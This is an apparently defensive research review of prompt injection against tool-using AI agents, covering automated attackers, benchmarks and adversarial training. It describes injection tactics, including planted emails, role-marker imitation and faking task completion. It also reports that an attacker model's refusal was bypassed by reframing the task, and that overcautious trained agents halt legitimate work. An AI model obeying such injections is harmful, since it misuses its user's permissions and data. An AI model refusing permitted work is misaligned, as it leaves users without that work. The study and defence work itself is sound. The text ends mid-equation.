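# Defending tool-using AI agents with adversarial training on newly found attacks and safeguards outside the model

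## How agents are hijacked and where a defence can act

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as email, a browser, files or payments, and reading what they return. Much of what it reads comes from people its user doesn't know, such as those who send email, write web pages or edit shared documents. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in content the agent will read, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The term dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system and leaves text where the system will pick it up.

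Developers defend agents by training the model and by building safeguards around it. They first use automated red-teaming, in which a program (usually another language model) searches for injections that succeed. Adversarial training then updates the model's weights on those attacks so that it learns to ignore them and still finish the user's task. Developers also add system-level safeguards, such as limits on tools, filters, and pauses for the user's approval.

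OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no significant adoption of the technique by attackers as of that November. Real cases have since accumulated. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a coding agent read a specially written GitHub issue title and then ran the attacker's code. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security firm Barracuda on phishing emails that contain a lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Many injections are not hostile. SecurityWeek reported that when Google researchers searched stored copies of public web pages for known patterns, they found pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to deter AI agents, along with some malicious attacks.

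### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack. A user asks an agent to review unread email and summarise the key points. One of the unread messages is from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how such an agent runs, using OpenAI's coding agent as the example. Applied to the inbox, the loop goes like this:

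1. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a request to fetch the unread messages.
3. The software runs the call and appends the result, the full text of the messages, to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which either requests another tool call or writes a final message to the user. A final message ends the loop.

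A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, though the inbox summary should need one or two. If the injection works, the model's next output after step 3 is a search for tax documents, followed by a call to send them. Both calls are valid, and the software runs them with the user's own permissions. The hostile message also stays in the prompt, so it can influence every later action.

Each item in the initial prompt has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Chen and colleagues note that well-written software also prevents text in one item from breaking out into another. But to the model, the role labels are just more input. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A parameterised database query fixes in advance which part is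 the command, so the database can never run the data as an instruction. A language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports, from probes of models' internal representations, that when a text's style conflicts with its role label, style dominates, and the model represents the injected text as if it came from the role that the text imitates.

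David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The agent holds the user's privileges, and a stranger who has none gets the agent to use them.

### Why refusing is not enough

In a jailbreak, the user wants something harmful and words the request to get past the model's training. The model can refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest. If the email agent stops when it meets the tax message, the documents are safe, but the user gets no summary. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the agent to complete the user's task without carrying out the attacker's in the same run. The agent has to ignore the injection while still using the honest content around it, some of which may be in the same email.

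An agent can be too distrustful of what it reads. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAISED* that tool outputs often contain instructions the agent needs. In one of their tests, a user authorises a password change, and the agent has to retrieve a verification code through its tools and enter it. The undefended model does this, but a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code, despite an instruction to complete the task end to end.

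Chen and colleagues define the problem more narrowly. They assume that the agent knows which inputs to trust, and they exclude cases where it should follow an instruction in untrusted data because the instruction fits the user's request. This definition is reasonable for the inbox summary, where the agent doesn't need instructions from any email. But it excludes the password change, so a defence can do well on the narrower problem and still fail on that task.

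The user's wording also affects how easily an agent can be hijacked. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". After a request like that, forwarding a document might be legitimate, so the agent loses the clearest sign of an attack, which is an action outside what the user asked for.

### What the attacker can do

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, know and query. In the notation of He and colleagues, the model at step *t* sees the context

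*H*ₜ = (*s*, *t*ᵤ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁…*o*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the system prompt, *t*ᵤ the user's task, the *a* terms the agent's past actions and the *o* terms what the tools returned. The attacker can alter only some of the *o* terms, which in the inbox case means sending an email. The attacker cannot edit the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, the model's weights or the software that runs the tools.

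He and colleagues assume a more knowledgeable attacker, who knows the agent's architecture, its input format and how the defence works, and can query the deployed agent repeatedly and watch what it does. Chen and colleagues also give the attacker the user's exact prompt and the legitimate data, which a stranger sending an email would rarely have. They acknowledge that this favours the attacker. Both groups focus on attacks that don't need access to the model's weights. The deployed agent is not told whether a message contains an injection, where the injection is or what it is meant to make the agent do.

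Dhouib and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who writes injections in advance and does not change them in response to the agent's behaviour (a static attack). In an adaptive attack, the attacker rewrites the injection over many attempts based on how the defended agent responds. This is a much harder test, so a low success rate for static attacks does not show that a defence would stop adaptive ones.

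### Three measures

Researchers mostly report three rates. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, called agent compromise. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when someone has tampered with the content it reads.

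*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a still widely used test environment with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection.

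The invented counts below show why one rate is not enough. Each agent attempts 100 ordinary tasks and 100 tasks under attack.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attacker's tasks carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Halts when it meets an injection | 79 | 8 | 2 |
| Follows no instruction in any tool output | 55 | 54 | 2 |
| Ignores the injection and carries on | 79 | 77 | 2 |

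The three defended agents have the same ASR, 2%. But the agent that halts is nearly useless under attack, and anyone who can send it an email can stop it working. The agent that follows no instruction in any tool output completes almost as many tasks under attack as without one (54 against 55), because the defence already prevents it from completing 25 of the 80 tasks it used to complete, a loss that only shows up in benign utility.

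The undefended agent's 70% and 40% add up to more than 100%, so in some runs it both gave the user a summary and sent the attacker the tax documents. *Learning to Inject* (2026) treats this as the more dangerous kind of successful attack, since the user may never notice.

Papers also differ in how they count such runs, so comparing utility under attack across them is risky. Suppose the undefended agent finished the user's task in 25 of its 40 compromised runs. He et al. would count all 70 completed tasks towards utility under attack, including these 25. Debenedetti et al. count only runs without adversarial side effects, which leaves 45. *Learning to Inject* scores a case as 1 if any attempted attack achieves both the user's task and the attacker's, so a high score there can reflect stealthy attacks rather than a robust agent.

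A low ASR can also reflect a model's incompetence rather than its resistance to injection. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that less capable models tended to be harder to attack, and suggested that these models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

Dhouib and colleagues tested their training method in AgentDojo on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and utility under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, while benign utility fell by one percentage point. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, was equally robust but reduced benign utility by seven points. The attacks were static, so the 1.0% is weak evidence of robustness against a persistent attacker. The difference in utility between the two methods is still informative, and ASR alone would not have shown it.

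### Where a defence can act

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) groups defences by where they operate, from input construction to checks just before a tool runs. The inbox example has five such places, and a defence can act at two of them before the user types anything.

The first place a defence can act is the model's weights. A developer can train the model to rank instructions by how much it should trust their source, which is the subject of OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), or train it on injections that have succeeded. If the training works, the model reads the tax message and carries on summarising.

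The developer also chooses which tools the agent can use. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read it but not to send it. Withholding the send function blocks the forwarding, whatever the model outputs. David C similarly recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The drawback of withholding the send function is that the agent also cannot reply to email.

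A defence can act next on the incoming content. An input filter can inspect each message for injected instructions before the agent acts on it, and software can strip out invisible text, as Barracuda recommends. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns against relying on filtering, because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering. Detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. Outside researchers reported one attack in 2025 that imitated a routine follow-up about company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing.

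If the model does request the forwarding, the software still has to run the call, so an action monitor can inspect it first and block it. The monitor might do so because sending tax documents to a stranger has nothing to do with summarising unread email. ChatGPT has a check of this type, Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. If it finds any, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

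The last point where a defence can act is when the user is asked to approve a consequential action. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This protects the tax documents only if the user checks the recipient and the attachments before approving.

A well-trained model can resist many attacks on its own. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. All of the about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison still advised against deploying such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

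Developers pair training with outside safeguards mainly because training makes agent compromise less likely, and the safeguards limit the damage when it happens anyway. When OpenAI updated its Atlas browser agent in December 2025, it said it was combining automated attack discovery "with adversarial training and system-level safeguards", and it conceded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) takes the same view of the problem. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

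## Finding new attacks automatically

Adversarial training needs injections that succeed against the model, often thousands across hundreds of tasks. People can't write them fast enough, so developers automate the work. They run the agent in a sandbox with simulated accounts and give an attacking program a place to plant text and a goal, such as getting the agent to forward tax documents. They then use ordinary code to check whether the agent carried out the goal. The attacking program can use the model's gradients, search by trial and error, or be a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

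### Gradient-based attacks

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers first built for jailbreaks, needs access to the target model's weights. It surrounds the attacker's goal with filler tokens and takes as its target a reply that the model would give if it were about to comply. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make that reply more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

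In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to AgentDojo. With 30 adjustable tokens and 800 rounds of swaps, it reached an attack success rate of 23.0% against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Each run took about an hour and a half on a high-end GPU. Optimising a single string to work across 18 task pairs took about 22 hours and reached 24.1%.

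GCG is poorly suited to attacking agents. It makes an agreeable reply more likely, but the attack only succeeds if the agent calls a specific tool with the right recipient or amount. *Learning to Inject* argues that a higher chance of agreement only weakly predicts whether the right call follows. The gradients may not help much either. When Hofer and colleagues chose the token swaps at random on two of AgentDojo's four suites, the attack did at least as well (about 33% ASR, against 25% with gradients). The strings also rarely transfer between model families. Those optimised on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer attacking their own model doesn't need the strings to transfer, but each one still takes a long run to produce.

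### Search-based attacks

Search needs only the ability to query the agent. It uses an attacker model, the target agent and a judge model in a loop:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a candidate injection.
2. Software plants the candidate in a tool output and runs the agent.
3. The judge model reads what the agent did and scores how close it came to the attacker's task.
4. The attacker model receives the score and writes a revised candidate.

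PAIR runs this loop as a conversation between the attacker model and the target. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several revisions of each candidate and drops those with low scores. Genetic search keeps a varied pool of candidates and mutates them over many generations, without pruning early. All three methods need the score because most early candidates fail outright, and the attacker model uses it to distinguish the failures that came close.

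In tests by Hofer and colleagues, TAP had an attack success rate of 44.6% on Qwen3-4B, nearly double GCG's, and each TAP run took about 0.6 hours. GPT-5 was much harder to attack, with an average success rate under 5%. But when TAP was used to search for one injection to use across many tasks, at least one of four attempts succeeded on 30% of the task pairs.

These results depend heavily on the helper models. On Qwen3-4B, the judge flagged every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it flagged were real. The attacker model can also refuse. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of outcomes were blank injections until Hofer and colleagues reframed the job as a sandboxed security assessment, which cut the figure to 2%. Some injections contained warnings to the target that they were malicious. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 raised the ASR of the task-universal attack on Qwen3-4B from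 10.7% to 45.2%. A low ASR under search may therefore only reflect a weak attacker model.

The main drawback of search is that it starts again for every case. He et al. allowed TAP and genetic search about 250 attempts each per task pair, and calculated that running both on 420 pairs could take 209,160 runs for each agent tested.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning shares the work of finding attacks across tasks by training one attacker model on many of them, so a success on one task changes what the model writes for the next. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-Hammer, which was built this way. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a second tool, designed for targets with strong defences.

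Both tools use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each goal, the attacker model writes a group of injections, and software runs the agent on each one. Injection *i* receives the reward

*r*ᵢ = 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO then compares each injection with the rest of its group by computing an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the mean reward in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation. Training makes injections with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

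Wen and colleagues used groups of eight. Suppose that one of the eight injections succeeds. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Other outcomes give:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
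| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

(With no spread in the rewards the formula gives 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero.)

When all eight attempts in a group fail, the attacker model learns nothing from that group. Against a well-defended agent, this happens in nearly every group at the start of training, so plain GRPO barely improves the attacker.

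Wen and colleagues get around this by training against an easy target and a robust one at once, with partial reward for breaking only one of them. Some of the strategies that work on the easy target also work on the robust one. RL-Hammer reached 98% ASR against GPT-4o on InjecAgent, a simple benchmark where the agent has two tools. On AgentDojo it reached 51%, which is close to the ceiling because GPT-4o carried out the attacker's tasks only 63% of the time even when they came directly from the user. RL-Hammer's injections also read like ordinary prose, so a filter for improbable text caught none of them, compared with 85% of GCG's.

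*Learning to Inject* instead fills the gap with a feedback model that compares each candidate with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed, so even eight failed candidates get different rewards. The method trains afresh on each task pair with a budget of 260 queries, so in practice the effort it takes is closer to that of search. It reached 58% ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best pre-written template.

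Yin and colleagues keep a single target and change the training. The first change in their method, PISmith, is a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the attacker model's output is, whenever entropy falls below a set level. Without the bonus, when successes are rare, GRPO reinforces the exact wording of the few that occur, so entropy collapses and the model stops producing other attacks. The bonus is largest when almost all attempts fail and shrinks to a small base value once half succeed.

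PISmith also gives extra weight to rare successes. With the published settings, a lone success in a group of eight gets a weight of 1 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.125)/0.5 = 4, which raises its advantage from 2.65 to about 10.6. Together the two changes raised average single-attempt ASR from 5% to 87% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model trained to resist injections. The average covers 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks, which are easier to attack than agents. On AgentDojo, PISmith reached 24% ASR against GPT-5-nano, and 52% after Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks.

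### Which attacker for which job

Yin and colleagues counted the queries that each tool sent to Meta-SecAlign-8B across 1,700 test cases.

| Attacker | Queries for training | Queries for attacking | Single-attempt ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 0 | 74,460 | 16% |
| TAP | 0 | 82,110 | 11% |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 17,000 | 48% |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 87% |

TAP used about 48 queries per case, while a trained attacker used 10. At those rates, PISmith needs fewer queries than TAP in total, including training, only after about 390 cases. For a test on 40 cases, TAP would need about 1,900 queries and PISmith about 15,400, nearly all of them for training. The ASR column probably understates how well search can work, because all four tools used attacker models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Hofer and colleagues showed that TAP does much better with a stronger one.

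He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is suited to producing training data, and search to testing. This seems right, because a training set needs thousands of successful attacks, which a trained attacker can write with little compute. Testing requires strong attacks on a limited number of cases, and search adapts to the particular agent under test, even one that a developer has just hardened. OpenAI gives a related reason for using reinforcement learning to train the attacker for its browser agent: realistic attacks take many steps, and the signs of success are sparse and delayed.

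### More successes, but not a better training set

The PIPETTE study (He et al.) tested whether the attacker with the highest ASR is the best source of training data. It ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 task pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's task. The pairs came from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with longer, more open-ended tasks. The targets were two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the task pairs at least once and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

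He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. They attacked the retrained agents on 40 held-out task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that had not supplied training data: TAP, genetic search and a static attack that imitates the markers a chat system uses to separate roles. The worst-case ASR is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

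| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four settings. But the gaps on Llama-3.1-8B are one case and two cases, so the evidence that PISmith's data was worse comes mostly from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The gap there is eight cases, a little under two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The more robust agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (54.6%, compared with 60.8% for the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and 61.9% for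 the original model), so part of its robustness may come from doing less.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that, on Qwen3-4B, the defender got no clear benefit from PISmith breaking twice as many tasks or supplying two-thirds more injections.

### Mode collapse

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, in which a trained attacker keeps repeating a few kinds of output. The attack reward encourages this because eight copies of one trick get the same reward as eight different tricks, and repeating a trick that works is a surer way to get reward than trying a new one that may fail. An agent retrained on thousands of rewordings of the same trick may learn to ignore that trick and little else.

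Wen and colleagues had already seen this in RL-Hammer. A training run tended to converge on one pattern that worked for many goals, although runs with different random seeds could settle on different patterns. They added a reward for variety, using four measures: word overlap, two measures of similarity in meaning, and a language model's judgement. The attacker's variety scores improved, and ASR stayed at 97% or higher.

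When they read the injections, they found that the attacker had raised each score in the easiest way, without changing its underlying strategy. It had changed letter case and swapped some words when the reward measured word overlap, and put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection when the reward was based on meaning.

These measures fail because they compare whole strings. Two injections can both claim that the user's task is already finished but share hardly any words, especially if they mention different people and account numbers. Adding an unrelated question to an injection changes the overall meaning of the text but leaves the attack the same. PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards variety in individual tokens. It also shrinks as the success rate rises, which is when the attacker has found something to repeat. This is reasonable for Yin and colleagues'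 purpose of breaking a given defence, since one reliable trick is enough.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker receives an extra reward for successful injections that use a strategy missing from its collection. To recognise one, the system maintains a strategy dictionary:

1. When an injection succeeds, a small language model writes one or more records of how it works. Each record contains a short name, the relevant passage and an explanation, free of task details, of how that passage diverts the agent.
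2. An embedding model converts each explanation into a vector. Dictionary learning then looks for 32 basic vectors, called strategy primitives, that can approximately rebuild all the explanations when combined a few at a time.
3. A language model names and describes each primitive, and the system merges near-duplicates. One primitive consists of pretending that the current task has ended. Another disguises the attacker's goal as an item of workflow metadata.
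4. For each new injection, the system finds the five primitives that contribute most to rebuilding its explanation. A grader model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the attack. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this rating is the Explainability Score (ES).
5. The attacker receives a coverage reward based on the score.
6. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old records and adds new ones from injections that scored below 0.5.

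Step 2 minimises

½‖**X** − **DΓ**‖² + *α*‖**Γ**‖₁

where the columns of **X** are the explanations, the columns of **D** are the primitives, and **Γ** records how much of each primitive goes into each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many primitives at once, and *α* sets the balance between them.

The coverage reward in step 5 is

*r*_cov = *r*_atk × (1 − ES)

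where *r*_atk is the ordinary attack reward of 0 or 1. A reworded version of a familiar trick might succeed with an ES of 0.9 and earn 0.1. A success that the dictionary explains poorly, with an ES of 0.2, would earn 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing however strange it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing gibberish.

PIPETTE normalises the attack and coverage rewards separately within each group and gives coverage half the weight of attack success. When every injection in a group succeeds, the advantage from attack success is zero for all of them, but their coverage rewards can still differ, so the attacker can keep learning.

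Step 6 rebuilds the dictionary to prevent two shortcuts. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one new trick and repeat it for the rest of training. If each rebuild used only recent attacks, the attacker could return to old tricks after the dictionary had dropped them.

He and colleagues also used the ES to check whether the older tools had stopped finding new strategies. They built dictionaries from each tool's successes at successive points in training and measured how well the dictionaries explained the unseen static attack. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two rebuilds. PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60.

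This supports the mode collapse explanation, but nobody has checked the grader against human labels, and PIPETTE's attacker trained on a reward from the same scoring system. The fall in PISmith's score is also odd, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove the strategies already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rarer ones when the system fits the dictionary. If so, the score partly reflects how the dictionary summarises the attacks.

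### What the broader attacks achieved

Retraining agents on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 10.0% with reinforcement learning and 5.0% with supervised training. These agents used the same two training methods as before, without PIPETTE's own defensive training, so the improvement comes from the attacks.

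Training still made both models less useful. Qwen3-4B's benign utility fell from 61.9% to 59.8% with reinforcement learning and to 58.8% with supervised training. Llama-3.1-8B's fell further, from 40.2% to 35.1% and 29.9% respectively. The Llama model with the 5.0% ASR therefore completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than it did before training.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the coverage reward, because PIPETTE also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. A larger collection alone hadn't helped PISmith, but it may have helped here. PIPETTE also drew 12 task pairs at each training step, while RL-Hammer and PISmith drew four, and a wider spread of tasks could produce more varied attacks even without the coverage reward. Switching off that reward and keeping everything else the same would be a cleaner test. He and colleagues acknowledge these differences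 and don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap between the older tools.

For the 40 test cases, He and colleagues chose pairs on which static attacks had already compromised the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results are a stress test on known weak spots and don't measure how often attacks would succeed across ordinary work. Each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the best result, 2.5%, is a single compromised case.

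### What to log

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered, because a count of successful attacks mainly measures "how busy the red team was". A team running its own attacker can count distinct techniques during testing.

For every attempt, including failures, the team should record the task pair, the injection, the training step, the random seed and a description of the strategy. It should also record whether a code check found that the agent carried out the attacker's task, since judge models overcount successes. Recording failures lets the team see which groups gave the attacker nothing to learn from.

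At regular intervals, such as PIPETTE's 25 steps, the team can then plot:

- the total number of successes
- the number of distinct strategies among them
- the share of recent successes that use the most common strategy
- how well the collection explains a fixed set of attacks from another source, which the attacker never trained on

If the number of successful attacks keeps rising while the number of strategies and the score on outside attacks stay flat, the attacker is probably rewording attacks it has already found. Restarting with a new seed is an easy first response, because different RL-Hammer runs could settle on different patterns. The team can also widen the range of training tasks or add a coverage reward.

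Someone should also read a sample of the injections from each interval. Wen and colleagues discovered that their variety scores were misleading only when they read the text, and a model that labels strategies could make mistakes that no plot would show.

The most direct check, which also takes the most compute, is to retrain one copy of the agent on the attacks collected up to the previous checkpoint and another on the full collection, then compare their ASR on held-out attacks and their benign utility. If adding the newer attacks doesn't change the ASR, there is little reason to keep collecting more of the same kind.

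## Training the agent to ignore the attacks found

To train a model on an injection, developers need two versions of the same task, one with clean data and one with the injection added. The model receives the injected version, and the clean version shows what it should do. Developers can build these pairs only in training, where they know which text came from the attacker.

The simplest method trains the model to copy a recorded good response. Preference optimisation trains it to favour a good response over one that follows the attack. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act and rewards it based on the outcome. Each method can make an agent much harder to hijack, but can also make it worse at ordinary tasks.

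### Imitating clean behaviour

For imitation (supervised fine-tuning), He and colleagues run the undefended agent on a clean task and keep the run if it succeeds. They then add an injection to one of the tool outputs and train the agent to take the same actions anyway. Training minimises

−Σₜ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

where *π* is the model in training, *a*ₜ is the recorded action at step *t*, and *H*′ₜ is the context with the injection in it. The loss is low when the model gives the recorded actions a high probability. In the inbox example, the training input contains the tax message, but the target is still a summary of the other emails.

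*StruQ* (2024) was an early defence of this kind. Its software front end keeps the user's prompt separate from outside data, and it trains a base model (one that has not yet learned to follow instructions) to answer queries in that format. In tests at the time, the trained models resisted a wide range of injections written by people, with little loss of usefulness. They resisted optimised attacks better than undefended models did, but not reliably. Later methods keep the separation between prompt and data.

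Imitation training made one of He and colleagues' agents much worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (40.21%) before imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 15 (15.46%) afterward. Its worst-case attack success rate, 15.0%, does not reflect this loss. Qwen3-4B's completion rate fell from 61.86% to 49.48% after training on the same attacks. Both training sets included clean runs meant to prevent such losses.

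He and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of feedback. A recorded run shows one correct path, so the agent doesn't learn what to do after it takes a different step. If training also pushes the agent towards abandoning a task whenever a document contains something phrased as a command, the recorded runs don't correct that habit.

### Preferring the right response

Preference optimisation adds an example of what not to do. Each training case has an injected input *x*′, a desirable response *y*⁺ that answers the user, and an undesirable response *y*⁻ that carries out the injected task. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of *y*⁺ relative to *y*⁻.

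SecAlign applied DPO to prompt injection and reported good robustness with a negligible loss of usefulness. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) then tested it on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and on agent tasks. In AgentDojo, the attack success rate against SecAlign was zero, but nearly all its other scores were also zero.

| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
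| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign, injections only at the end of the data | 15.5% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign, responses written by GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign always placed the training injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system prompt, so the trained model ignored the request and returned an empty response. Meta-SecAlign places about half of the injections at the start of the data, so the model can't learn to identify an injection by its position alone.

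SecAlign took its example responses from an old OpenAI model, so part of the training went into imitating that model's style. Meta-SecAlign instead has the undefended model write both responses, *y*⁺ from the clean input and *y*⁻ from the injected task alone. Responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave worse results on both measures, so matching the trained model's own style seems to matter more than response quality.

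The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% came from training that happened to fix a fault in the undefended Llama model, which often failed to produce a valid tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop. Chen and colleagues could not determine why training fixed this, and the rise isn't a general benefit of the method. On Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open-weight model, benign utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%. The drop was larger for the small version. In tests by He and colleagues, the released 8-billion-parameter model completed 29.90% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 40.21% for the original.

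Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rates were measured mostly against static attacks. *Learning to Inject* reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 21.88% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, where pre-written templates failed outright. On SEP, a benchmark of short text tasks with an instruction hidden in the data, the trained attacker PISmith succeeded in 94.0% of cases against the Qwen3.6-27B version and 97.9% against the undefended model.

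### Rewarding the outcome

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks that contain attacks and receives a reward based on what it did. He et al. give a reward of 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. *ToolHazard* (2026), which trains agents in 60 simulated environments, calculates the reward by subtracting the attacker's success from the user's.

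| What the agent completed | Reward in He et al. | Reward in ToolHazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the user's task | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Neither task | 0 | 0 |
| Only the attacker's task | 0 | −1 |

Both use GRPO, the algorithm that also trains the attackers. Unlike imitation, GRPO gives the agent feedback on its own actions. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B had a benign utility of 29.90%, almost twice its score after imitation. But that was still a quarter below the original model's, and its worst-case attack success rate was higher, at 25.0%.

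A single reward for the whole run gives the agent little information about what went wrong. Suppose one email agent stops when it reaches the tax message, and another writes the summary but also forwards the documents. Both score 0 under either scheme. The first needs to learn to continue the task, while the second did most of the work correctly and needs to learn to leave out the few actions that forwarded the documents.

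*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3.6-27B, which was trained using GRPO and a judge model that rewarded responses that did not follow the injection. After training, benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 92.8% to 82.5%, and PISmith still succeeded on 61.2% of SEP cases within ten attempts.

### SecPO: replacing an insecure reference

SecPO, published in October 2026, keeps the preference pairs of Meta-SecAlign and changes both the loss and the attacks. Chen and colleagues trace part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to the DPO loss:

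−log *σ*( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*′)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*′)] )

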